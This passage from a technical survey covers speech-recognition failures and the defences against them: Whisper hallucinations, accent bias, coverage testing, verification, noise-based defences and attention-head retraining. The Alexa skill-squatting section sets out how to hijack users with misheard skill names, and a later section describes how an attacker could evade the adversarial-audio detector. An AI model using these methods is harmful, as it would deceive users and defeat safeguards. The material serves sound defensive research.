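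As a made-up example, suppose a speaker has finished a sentence, and the decoder must either end the transcript or write "thank". Many videos in its training data ended with thanks, so based on the text alone, "thank" has a probability of 60% and stopping has 40%. If the model recognises the rest of the recording as silence, the sound might fit stopping 100 times better than it fits "thank". The probability of stopping is then 40/(40 + 0.6), or about 99%. If the rest is a hum that fits both options equally well, the probability of "thank" stays at 60%, so the decoder writes it. The text then makes "you for watching" likely, and the sound does not make stopping any more likely.

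Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording to test how a decoder behaves with less sound, then counted the extra words in the transcripts. Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops that repeated the same phrase. Wav2Vec 2.0, which has no language model, produced garbled words but almost no loops. The difference supports the idea that loops come from the decoder.

But a powerful language model doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B inserted only 1,353 words in the same test, and just 3% of them were in loops. The Granite models, which also use a large language model, looped much more often. They compress the sound heavily first, so Ginjala and colleagues suspect that how much acoustic detail reaches the language model matters more than the language model's size. The models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate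 the cause.

Speech can trigger hallucinations too, if the model has trouble with the accent. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0%, higher than the 17.6% of the much smaller Whisper small. The larger model inserted almost ten extra words for every hundred spoken, compared with about one for American accents. One speaker's "you should just grow sea monkeys" became "we should just go and see what happens". About 43% of the extra words were in repetition loops, so a small number of badly failed transcripts may account for much of the rate.

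Adding silence to recordings can also affect some accents more than others. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a pause equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. Longer pauses didn't widen the gap in this way, and the researchers suspect a short pause is enough to start loops for certain accents.

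### Recordings without speech

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on more than 300,000 recordings without speech, including animal noises, machinery, static and silence. The correct transcript was always empty, so any text was a hallucination. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

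The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half of the hallucinations, with "thank you" making up 25% and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Another common output was "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling site. Whisper appears to have learned such phrases from video subtitles, which may contain thanks or credits while nobody is speaking.

The length of a recording mattered more than the kind of sound. In a smaller test, Whisper invented text for 52% of 1-second recordings, 12% of 10-second recordings and 62% of 30-second recordings. The same sound often produced different text when the researchers cut it to a different length. They also added sounds before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of transcripts when the added sound lasted 1 second and in 44.5% when it lasted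 30 seconds.

Because the phrases recur, software can search for them. Barański and colleagues made a list of phrases that Whisper had invented at least five times and that are rare in ordinary English. Their filter removes repeated loops from a transcript and then deletes any phrase on the list. They tested it on speech with added sounds that they hadn't used to make the list, and compared it with other methods:

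| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% |
| Phrase list and loop removal | 17.1% |
| Speech detector that removes non-speech sound first | 8.0% |
| Speech detector, phrase list and loop removal | 6.5% |

Inserted words pushed the unprotected rate above 100%. The researchers chose conditions that provoke hallucinations, so ordinary recordings would have far fewer errors.

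The list can't catch a sentence that Whisper invents only once, and about a third of the hallucinations in the main collection were unique. It also leaves out "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people say it so often that deleting it would damage many correct transcripts. Even a rare phrase may be genuine, since someone recording a video may say "thanks for watching". Barański and colleagues suggest adapting the list to its use. For example, a hospital could safely delete subtitle credits from a doctor's dictation. Other researchers have tried to fix the problem inside Whisper itself.

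### Medicine, courts and hiring

Companies already sell speech recognition for settings where an invented sentence could do serious harm. One of the eight services in the dysarthria test, Deepgram's Nova-3 Medical, is made for medical use. *Careless Whisper* lists medical care and the surveillance of prisoners among existing uses of speech recognition. It warns that a hallucination could add a drug to a patient's notes or attribute invented words to a defendant, but it doesn't document a case of either.

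Even a low hallucination rate can matter in a long conversation. If a 15-minute medical consultation is split into 90 ten-second clips, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, the transcript has about a 72% chance of containing at least one. A doctor who reads the notes straight away may notice the error, but someone who reads them a year later can check only if the clinic has kept the recording.

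That calculation uses the rate from spring 2023, and Whisper has since improved. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 problem clips to the service again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. They credit updates to Whisper in late November, one of which let users skip silence. They also found one new hallucination in a random sample of 250 clips, but that sample is too small to measure a rate near 1%. OpenAI's published large-v3 model still invented text easily in later tests by Barański and colleagues and by Ginjala and colleagues, so anyone who runs that model needs separate protection against hallucinations.

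Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues took this as a sign that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours its competitors. A fair test would also require searching for clips on which the other recognisers invent text.

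An employer may have software transcribe a video interview and score the transcript, so an applicant could be rejected because of words the recogniser invented. New York City requires employers to audit such systems for bias. Koenecke and colleagues argue that using a recogniser that works badly for people with speech disabilities could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

### When a mishearing leads to an attacker's app

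An ordinary error can become a security hole if it is predictable. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, which studied skills, the third-party apps that Alexa users open by saying their names. Since 2017, Alexa has been able to open skills the user never installed, so a misheard name can open an unknown developer's skill.

The team had Alexa transcribe recordings of 188 single words by 60 Americans from six regions, and repeated each recording 50 times. Alexa was right 68.9% of the time. Most of its mistakes varied, which makes them useless to an attacker. It transcribed "unadvised" in 147 different ways. But Alexa got 24 words wrong more than half the time, and for each of them, more than half of the errors were the same wrong answer, such as "call" for "coal" or "sale" for "sail".

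If Alexa tends to mishear a skill's name, an attacker can give a malicious skill the misheard name. When a user asks for the real skill, Alexa opens the attacker's. Unlike someone who mistypes a web address, the user has said the right name and may not realise anything is wrong.

The researchers used half of the speakers to predict 27 pairs of confusable names, then tested the pairs on the other half to see whether the errors would carry over to new voices. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. It did so 100% of the time for "coal" and "call", 17.8% for "bean" and "been", and 3.1% for "main" and "Maine". The researchers couldn't explain why "boil" never opened "Boyle", even though Alexa usually made that mistake when it transcribed the word on its own.

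An attacker could predict some of Alexa's errors without recordings of every skill's name. Kumar and colleagues worked out which speech sounds Alexa tends to confuse and used this to predict errors for 12,869 other words. Their predictions were right for 28.8% of those words. They also found 381 pairs of existing skills whose names Alexa might confuse. "Phish Geek" gave facts about the band Phish, but one user complained of hearing about fish with fangs, apparently because Alexa had opened "Fish Geek". The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name on purpose.

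Unequal accuracy lets an attacker target particular groups of speakers. Kumar and colleagues looked for errors that were predictable only for speakers of one gender or from certain regions. Alexa confused "fade" with "feed" 59% of the time for speakers from the Mid-Atlantic states, compared with 14.7% overall. Attacks using such errors had a significantly different success rate for the targeted group in 8 of 11 tests by region and 10 of 12 by gender. With only ten speakers from each region, the exact rates are uncertain.

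The team tested its skills only in a private developer environment, so the study doesn't show how many real users such a skill would affect or whether Amazon would have approved it. The researchers also built a demonstration that imitated the American Express skill, and they consider stolen passwords the most serious risk. They reported the attack to Amazon. Their rates apply to the Alexa of January 2018, not to its successor, Alexa+.

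Amazon could compare the pronunciation of a new skill's name with existing names before approving it. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that doesn't rely on Amazon's approval process. It protected about 91% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of about 20%. Attacks on a particular group are harder to screen for, because Amazon would have to know which words Alexa mishears for that group but not for others.

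## Testing recurrent recognisers as state machines

Tests of speech recognition usually compare transcripts with what people said. In 2018, software-testing researchers in Singapore, China and Japan began to examine the recogniser's hidden states as well. Their tools, DeepCruiser and its successor DeepStellar, treat a recurrent recogniser as a state machine, which moves between a limited number of states, and check which of those states a set of recordings reaches.

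### Hidden commands as a motive

In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues listed failures that made better testing urgent, including accidents involving Google's and Uber's self-driving cars. They also cited a 2018 New York Times article on the manipulation of Alexa and Siri by hidden voice commands, an example that Du, Xie and colleagues repeated a year later in *DeepStellar*. At the time, most popular open-source recognisers that turned sound directly into text used recurrent networks.

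Hidden commands justify analysing the network only if they exploit a flaw in it. An ultrasonic attack such as DolphinAttack exploits the microphone instead. The network's hidden states should be much the same as if someone had spoken the command aloud, so testing the network would not reveal a fault.

Adversarial audio is a good reason to test recurrent recognisers, because Carlini and Wagner's attack exploits the network itself. The DeepCruiser paper cites the attack among the threats to speech recognition. Ordinary errors are an equally good reason, and DeepCruiser mainly tests for those, by changing audio properties such as volume, speed and background noise.

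### Why unrolling wasn't enough

Researchers already had methods for testing feed-forward networks, in which information passes once through a fixed series of layers. One popular measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. An earlier tool, DeepTest, applied neuron coverage to recurrent networks by unrolling them, treating each time step as a separate layer.

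When a recurrent network is unrolled, the number of layers depends on the length of the recording. At 50 frames per second, a two-second command gives 100 layers and a five-second sentence gives 250, so coverage is a percentage of a different total for each recording length. DeepTest unrolled every input to a fixed number of steps. Du, Xie and colleagues criticise this approach as unscalable in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*.

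The layers of an unrolled network also have no fixed role. Layer 80 of an unrolled recogniser might process a vowel in one recording and silence in the next, whereas a given layer of a feed-forward image network extracts the same kind of feature from every picture.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, found another problem when they measured neuron coverage on a small recurrent language model. They counted each layer at each time step as one neuron, so two layers over ten steps gave 20 neurons. At most four inputs activated all of them, and once coverage reached 100%, it could no longer guide the search for errors. A finer count would have taken longer to reach 100%, but the result shows how poorly the measure fits such a network.

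### From hidden states to a Markov chain

DeepCruiser and DeepStellar build a simplified map of the hidden states in four steps:

1. Run the recogniser on recordings from its training data and save the hidden state after every time step. The sequence of states for one recording is called its trace.
2. Reduce each hidden state to $k$ numbers with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the saved states differ most.
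3. Divide the range of each of these numbers into $m$ equal intervals. This produces a grid of $m^k$ cells, and all hidden states in the same cell count as one state.
4. Count how often the traces move from each cell to each other cell.

In version 0.3.0 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and a fifth of the training data produced about 90 billion numbers. Reducing each state to three dimensions and dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives a grid of 1,000 cells, of which the training recordings reached 553.

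The counts give the probability of moving from cell $a$ to cell $b$:

$$P(a \to b) = \frac{\text{number of moves from } a \text{ to } b}{\text{number of all moves that start in } a}$$

A set of states with such probabilities is a Markov chain. Suppose there are four cells, A to D, and every move from A leads to B. The traces contain 40 moves that start in B: ten to A, ten to C, ten to D and ten that stay in B. Each of these four moves therefore has a probability of 10/40, or 25%. A trace that starts in A has a 1 × 0.25 = 25% chance of going to B and then C, and a 1 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% chance of staying in B for one extra step before going to C.

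In the recogniser, the current hidden state and the next slice of sound fully determine the next hidden state, but the chain ignores the sound and gives B the same four exits every time. DeepCruiser kept some information about the sound by using a Markov decision process, which has separate probabilities for each group of similar inputs. In the example, one group of sounds might lead from B only to C or D, with 50% probability each, and another group only to A or B. DeepStellar dropped the inputs, and Du and colleagues listed restoring them as future work.

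### Coverage and trace similarity

Basic state coverage measures how much of the map a set of test recordings reaches. If $S_M$ is the set of cells that the training recordings reached and $S_T$ is the set that the test recordings reach, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S_T \cap S_M|}{|S_M|}$$

A test set that reaches 144 of the 553 cells has 26% coverage. Transition coverage is calculated the same way for moves between cells. A separate measure counts cells that lie near the edge of the map and were never reached in training. The network's behaviour may be less predictable in those cells.

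To compare two recordings $x$ and $y$, DeepStellar divides the overlap of their cells by the union:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|}$$

If two recordings each reach 12 cells and share ten, their union has 14 cells and their similarity is 10/14, or 0.71. Du and colleagues got this value for recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", on a grid with three dimensions and five intervals. The traces clearly differed only in their later parts. Their transition similarity was lower, at 0.64. Transitions are a stricter test because two recordings can reach the same cells by different routes.

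The measured similarity between two recordings depends heavily on the size of the cells. Du and colleagues made 100 slightly altered versions of each of 100 recordings and compared every version with its original. With ten intervals per dimension, more than 90% of the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.3. With 100 intervals, more than 85% had a similarity of 0.1 or less. The finer grid registers small differences, but many of them may have no effect on the transcript.

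A useful similarity measure should fall as the transcript changes. The DeepCruiser paper calls the relationship between changes in state and errors strong, but supports this only with plots, not a correlation coefficient. DeepStellar's tests do give coefficients, where −1 means that the recordings with the least similar traces always have the most different transcripts and 0 means no relationship. The coefficients ranged from −0.06 to −0.62 across 13 grids and two versions of DeepSpeech, and were strongest on a grid with six dimensions and ten intervals. The relationship is real but modest, and it almost disappears on a badly chosen grid.

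### Twelve hours of altered recordings

DeepCruiser uses coverage to decide which recordings to keep altering. It picks a recording from a pool, alters it and transcribes the result. If the word error rate exceeds a threshold, the altered recording counts as a failed test. Otherwise, if the hidden states reach new cells, the altered recording joins the pool, and DeepCruiser may alter it again.

The eight possible changes are added noise, a different pitch, speed or volume, two frequency filters, compression of the volume range, and trimming silence. To keep the speech intelligible, the tool changes volume, speed and clarity at most once each. It still uses the original transcript as the correct answer, on the assumption that people will hear the same words.

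Du and colleagues started with 100 clear recordings and ran the tool on DeepSpeech for 12 hours. The table shows the results for four three-dimensional grids.

| Intervals per dimension | Cells reached in training | Coverage at the start | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

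Coverage rose by a similar amount on all four grids, between 17 and 24 percentage points. Du and colleagues conclude that the tool is more effective on finer grids because the relative increase was 416.4% on the finest grid and 65.5% on the coarsest, but the larger figure mostly reflects low starting coverage.

The experiment also had no comparison with random changes. Adding recordings can never lower coverage, so 12 hours of random changes would have raised it too, and the table doesn't show how much the guidance helped. The generated recordings did have higher average word error rates on finer grids, which is some evidence that reaching more cells is associated with more errors.

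In DeepStellar's tests on an older version of DeepSpeech, adversarial recordings raised coverage more than mildly altered ones did on a fine grid, but not on a coarse one. The coarse grid had three dimensions with ten intervals each, and 100 ordinary recordings covered 67.9% of its cells. Adding 1,100 recordings altered by mild noise or a change of speed raised this to 74.5%, and adding 1,100 adversarial ones instead raised it to 74.1%. On the much finer grid, coverage rose from 1.7% to 7.2% with the mildly altered recordings and to 13.9% with the adversarial ones.

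### Detecting adversarial speech

DeepStellar can also check a single recording for signs of an attack. It transcribes the recording, has a text-to-speech system read the transcript aloud, and compares the two traces. If someone said "open the door", the recording and the synthetic version should produce similar hidden states. If an attacker altered a recording of an unrelated sentence so that it would be transcribed as "open the door", the similarity should be lower. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the two cases by their similarity.

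To test this, Du and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method to produce 11 adversarial versions of each of 100 recordings, one for each target command. The 1,100 recordings took about 12 days to make on four graphics processors. The researchers trained the classifier on attacks using eight of the commands and tested it on attacks using the other three, so it had to recognise attacks with unfamiliar target sentences.

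Du and colleagues report that DeepStellar detected 89% of adversarial speech samples and 97% of adversarial images of handwritten digits, which a recurrent network classified. However, their results table shows that both figures are ranking scores, like those Pizarro and colleagues reported for their detector. The share of attacks caught would depend on the threshold and on how many false alarms the operator accepts.

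The speech score also comes from the best of 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure. Thirteen of them scored within one percentage point of 50%, which is no better than guessing. Most of these used fine grids. They probably scored badly because even two ordinary readings of a sentence share so few cells on a fine grid that every recording looks suspicious. Someone using the detector would have to choose a good grid in advance, and the study doesn't describe a separate set of recordings for choosing one.

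Du and colleagues tested adversarial speech only on DeepSpeech 0.1.1, because the attack software was incompatible with version 0.3.0. The shorter paper on the tool reports 5,000 adversarial samples per attack, but its speech scores are identical to those from the 1,100 recordings, so it adds no independent evidence.

Neither paper reports an attack by someone who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could try to make the altered recording's hidden states resemble those of a clean reading of the target command. The grid gives no useful gradient, like the audio tokens that AudioHijack had to work around, but the attacker could minimise the distance between the hidden states instead. This might or might not require louder noise. Other detectors in this field have performed well until someone optimised against them, so 89% is best taken as a result for attackers unaware of the detector.

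### Whether more coverage finds more errors

DeepStellar's strongest evidence for coverage comes from images. Du and colleagues started with 100 images of digits and gave several methods six hours to alter them so that a recurrent network would misclassify them.

| Method | Errors found, LSTM network | Errors found, GRU network |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 41,614 | 35,228 |
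| Random changes | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| DeepTest, with unrolling | 300 | 244 |

Testing guided by state coverage found about 39 times as many errors as random changes on one network, but only 3.5 times as many on the other. Guidance by transitions achieved the highest coverage, reaching at least as many cells as guidance by states and many more of the moves between them, but it found about half as many errors. Image classifiers are easier to test this way because their answers are either right or wrong, while a transcript can be slightly wrong.

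Guo and colleagues tested coverage on speech with RNN-Test, which uses gradients to search for small, harmful changes to the input. An LSTM network computes its hidden state from a second list of numbers, the cell state, and the two normally rise and fall together. RNN-Test searches for input changes that push them in opposite directions, on the theory that this will disrupt later steps. In one example, DeepSpeech's transcript changed from "the shop as closed on mondays" to "the shop as close tan monas".

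RNN-Test has two coverage measures, and neither needs a map of the training data. One counts the entries in the hidden state that have been the largest at some point, and the other counts the parts of the cell state's range that the inputs have reached. Guo and colleagues criticise DeepStellar's map because simplifying the states inevitably loses important features and takes extra computation.

On 20 recordings, RNN-Test's full method made DeepSpeech's transcript worse every time, while random noise did so 41% of the time. When coverage alone guided the changes, the rate was 40% with one measure and 55% with the other, compared with 10% for neuron coverage. Only the 55% rate was higher than the rate for random noise, and 20 recordings are too few for that difference to be strong evidence.

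Guo and colleagues also checked whether higher coverage went with worse performance, and found weak or negative correlations. They don't publish the values, and they tested their own coverage measures and neuron coverage, so the result doesn't directly refute DeepStellar. But it matches DeepStellar's image results, in which the highest coverage didn't produce the most errors. Coverage may still help testers find varied recordings, but high coverage is poor evidence that a recogniser is reliable.

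### Estimating robustness with Marble

The map can also be used to estimate how easily the network could go wrong on a particular input. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness as the probability that the output stays the same after a random change to one element of the input. Suppose a network classifies "I really like that movie" as positive, and "that" can become "the", "this" or itself with equal probability. If the output is positive for two of the three, the robustness at that word is 2/3.

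Measuring this directly takes many trials for every word. Marble runs the trials in advance on the training data and stores the average result for each combination of state and input group. It then looks up these values for each new sentence.

A plain grid would often put robust and fragile states into the same cell and average their robustness. Marble therefore starts with one large cell and looks for places where the stored average differs too much from the individual measurements. It sorts the states there into two groups by robustness, trains a classifier to draw a boundary between them, and repeats until the error is small enough. Unlike DeepStellar's equal intervals, the resulting cells reflect differences that affect the output.

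On a set of short texts that a network sorted by topic, Marble needed an average of 0.03 seconds per text. POPQORN, an earlier method, needed 52.8 minutes and completed only 42 texts before the researchers' time limit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because POPQORN calculates a guaranteed minimum disturbance, while Marble gives an estimate. Marble's time also excludes building the map, which took one to two minutes for this network and up to 47 minutes for a larger one.

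The estimates were still informative. Replacing the word Marble rated least robust with a synonym changed the classification 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.9% for POPQORN's choice and 11.7% for a random word. For the word Marble rated most robust, the rate was 4.2%. But about 40% of the transitions in new texts from this dataset were missing from the map, so Marble had no stored values for those exact transitions.

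Marble was tested only on text, and the paper leaves speech recognition to future work. Speech would be harder, because sound has no ready-made list of synonyms and one changed frame can alter a whole transcript. Testing it would require deciding which changes to the sound are realistic and which transcripts count as the same.

### Proofs for single spoken words

Testing can find errors but can't show that there are none. A verifier tries to prove that no disturbance up to a given size can change a network's answer. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to speech with a tool called Prover.

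Prover considers every recording that can be made by changing each sample of the original by up to a fixed amount. It calculates upper and lower limits on the values these recordings can produce at each step of the acoustic feature calculation and the network. It then bounds the difference between the correct word's score and each other word's score, which gives tighter limits than bounding the scores separately. If the lower limit on every difference is above zero, no disturbance up to that size can change the answer.

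The difficulty is that an LSTM network multiplies curved functions, such as

$$h = \sigma(o)\tanh(c)$$

where $h$ is an entry in the hidden state, $c$ is the corresponding entry in the cell state, and $\sigma(o)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it to pass on. Prover encloses this curved surface between two flat planes, which are much easier to calculate with. It fits a plane to sample points, then shifts it just far enough that the surface never crosses it.

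The planes always leave some extra room, so Prover may fail to prove something that is true. In an example with two possible answers, the tightest individual planes gave a lower limit of −0.11 for the correct answer's lead, which left open whether the true minimum was positive. Prover then combined several planes at each step, adjusting the combination to raise the final limit, and proved that the lead was always positive.

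Both speech networks were tiny, and neither transcribed sentences. One had two LSTM layers of 32 units each and recognised ten spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy. The other had two layers of 50 units and recognised 35 single words with 80% accuracy.

The disturbances were also tiny. For the digits, the faster version of Prover certified 86% of recordings against changes 90 decibels quieter than the recording, and 70% against changes 80 decibels quieter. For the 35 words, the more precise version certified 75% against changes 110 decibels quieter and 46% against changes 100 decibels quieter. These percentages cover only recordings that the network classified correctly.

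The changes Carlini and Wagner made to recordings to fool DeepSpeech were on average 31 decibels quieter than the original recording. The largest sample in a change 100 decibels quieter than the recording is almost 3,000 times smaller than in theirs. An ordinary 16-bit sound file can't store such a change, because its smallest step is about 90 decibels below the loudest possible sample. The proofs for digits at 80 decibels cover changes that a file can store, but not changes as large as those in published attacks.

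Longer recordings make the problem worse because the extra room between the planes accumulates from step to step. Ryou and colleagues cut images into slices and certified 91% with a network that read four slices, but 63% with a network of the same size that read seven. The spoken digits averaged about 15 frames, while a five-second recording in DeepSpeech has 250.

### Noise as a defence

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) describes a method that works with much larger models because it doesn't depend on their internals. The method adds random noise to several copies of a recording, transcribes each copy and combines the results. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered recordings are hard to tell apart, so the combined results for the two recordings should be nearly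 the same.

Olivier and Raj combined the transcripts of noisy copies of a recording using ROVER, an older method that lines up the transcripts and chooses each word by vote. They could not just take the most common transcript, as one can take the most common label from an image classifier, because 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different sentences. They usually used 16 copies, since voting time rises quickly with the number of copies.

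Noise also makes recognition less accurate. At the stronger of two noise levels, the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a recurrent recogniser, rose from 9.7% to 63%. Further training on noisy speech reduced it to 16%, and voting to 12%. For developers who can't retrain a model, Olivier and Raj tried a filter that removes some of the noise before transcription.

They then attacked the system with Carlini and Wagner's method, adapted to the defence. The attacker averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies so that the change to the audio would work despite the random noise. The table shows the results for 100 recordings. The last column shows how much quieter the attacker's change was than the speech, so a lower number means that the attacker needed a louder change.

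| Defence | Word error rate without an attack | Attacker's change, decibels below speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 |
| Weaker noise, retrained model | 11% | 14 |
| Weaker noise, filter only | 17% | 10 |
| Stronger noise, retrained model | 14% | 8 |
| Stronger noise, filter only | 31% | 5 |

The attack still came close to the attacker's text every time, with an error rate of at most 8%. But the speech had only about six times as much energy as the change (8 decibels), compared with 500 times for the undefended model. Like Dompteur, the defence forces an informed attacker to make a louder change. Olivier and Raj also tested a transformer, but only against attacks that aim to spoil the transcript.

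Olivier and Raj proved a guarantee as well. Suppose that noisy copies of a recording give a transcript with a word error rate below some limit, compared with a chosen sentence, with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then after any change smaller than $R$, more than half of the noisy copies still will. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the random noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

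$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. If $p$ is 0.9, $R$ is about $1.28\,\sigma$. In a five-second recording with 80,000 samples, the random noise has a size of about $\sigma\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or $283\,\sigma$, which is about 220 times $R$. The stronger noise was 7 to 11 decibels quieter than most of the speech, so the guarantee would cover only changes at least about 54 to 58 decibels quieter than most of the speech. It would not cover the change needed to attack the undefended model, which was only 27 decibels quieter.

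Checking the guarantee for a real recording means estimating $p$ reliably, which takes thousands of transcriptions. Olivier and Raj considered this impractical for large recognisers, and their measured results come from the 16-copy vote instead.

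## Looking inside current speech models

DeepStellar works because a recurrent network keeps everything it has processed so far in one hidden state. Most leading recognisers are now transformers, which have no such state. When Whisper's decoder writes a token, it uses attention to weigh every earlier token and the encoder's whole output. The stored information grows with every token, so there is no single list of numbers to place on a map.

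### State maps for language models

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adapts state maps to large language models. For each token, it treats the outputs of all the model's decoder blocks, the repeated units that make up the network, as the state. In Llama-7b, 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each give 131,072 numbers per token. LUNA then reduces these numbers to a smaller set, groups similar states and counts the moves between groups, much as DeepStellar does.

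Such a map leaves out more of a transformer than of a recurrent network, because a transformer's next state also depends directly on earlier tokens.

To detect false answers, LUNA labels each group of states with the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it. It then scores a new answer by averaging the labels along its path. One model's false answer, "Water vapor is denser than air", scored 0.04, and its path entered a group with a very low label at the word "denser".

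Song and colleagues tried 180 settings on three language models. The best single setting reached a ranking score of 0.90 at spotting faulty Python programs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Average detection scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across ten combinations of model and task, but these averages include only settings that passed a test of statistical significance. In one question-answering test, only 20% of settings passed, so a setting picked at random would probably do worse.

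LUNA hasn't been tried on speech, since all seven of its datasets are text or code. It could in principle work on Whisper's decoder, whose parameters are public. Researchers studying Whisper have instead looked for parts of the network that contribute to hallucinations.

### Calm-Whisper and the attention heads

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. The decoder of Whisper large-v3 has 32 layers with 20 heads each. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) looked for the heads most responsible for invented text by masking heads, which removes their contribution while the rest of the model runs normally.

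They used UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city noise. The unmodified model wrote something for 99.97% of them, and for 55% it wrote just "so". They masked heads by number, from 0 to 19, apparently in all layers at once. Masking head 1 reduced the rate most, by more than 30%, followed by heads 6 and 11. They then masked combinations of heads and checked accuracy on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings with a clean test set and a harder one.

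| Heads masked | Noise clips with text | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Masking also removes the heads' useful functions, if any. Wang and colleagues therefore restored the heads and retrained only heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer, on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. After five passes, the model wrote text for 15.51% of the noise clips, a reduction of more than 80%. The word error rate rose only to 2.19% on clean speech and 4.13% on difficult speech. When the team retrained the whole decoder instead, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate reached 100%.

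These results are impressive, but the team chose the heads using the same noise clips on which it reported the final rate. It also didn't retrain three other heads for comparison, so retraining any small part of the decoder might have worked. The "three heads" are really 96 of the decoder's 640, three in each layer. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so those with the same number in different layers may do quite different things.

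### Quiet models and real speech

A model can avoid hallucinations by writing less, even when someone is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested for this by having synthetic voices speak phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", in 83 languages. The unmodified Whisper large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the phrases.

Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without similar recordings of spoken phrases in the training data. Without those recordings, most of the models recovered only 55% to 60% of the phrases, although their word error rate on LibriSpeech hardly changed. Calm-Whisper's retraining used only sounds without speech, and its accuracy test used only LibriSpeech. It may therefore have stopped transcribing some short, genuine phrases without the test revealing it.

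Adding the spoken phrases to the training data improved recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs and reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31. Zolkepli's best model wrote words for 47.8% of those recordings, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and it also became less accurate across 58 languages. The training and test phrases came from the same synthetic speech systems, so the gain may be smaller with real voices.

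### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

Steering adjusts the numbers a model computes while it runs, without permanently changing its parameters as retraining does. It is hard to know which numbers to adjust because a network usually spreads one concept over many of them and uses each number for several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle these concepts. It rewrites a layer's output as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original output from that list:

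$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's output, $z$ is the list of features, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the lists $b$ so that $\hat{h}$ stays close to $h$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something more specific, such as laughter or a particular speech sound.

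In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on Whisper's encoder. For the small model, the autoencoder turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which 50 are active at a time. In a first steering test, the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper classed as speech fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering three times as strongly almost eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

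A follow-up, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, studied steering in more detail. It worked as follows:

1. The team ran Whisper on about 62,000 recordings, mostly of environmental sounds, and noted which ones it treated as speech.
2. A simple classifier learned to predict these mistakes from the autoencoder's features.
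3. The team selected the features with the most influence on the prediction, 25 for the small model and 10 for large-v3.
4. During transcription, it lowered the selected features that predicted a mistake and raised those that predicted a correct rejection.

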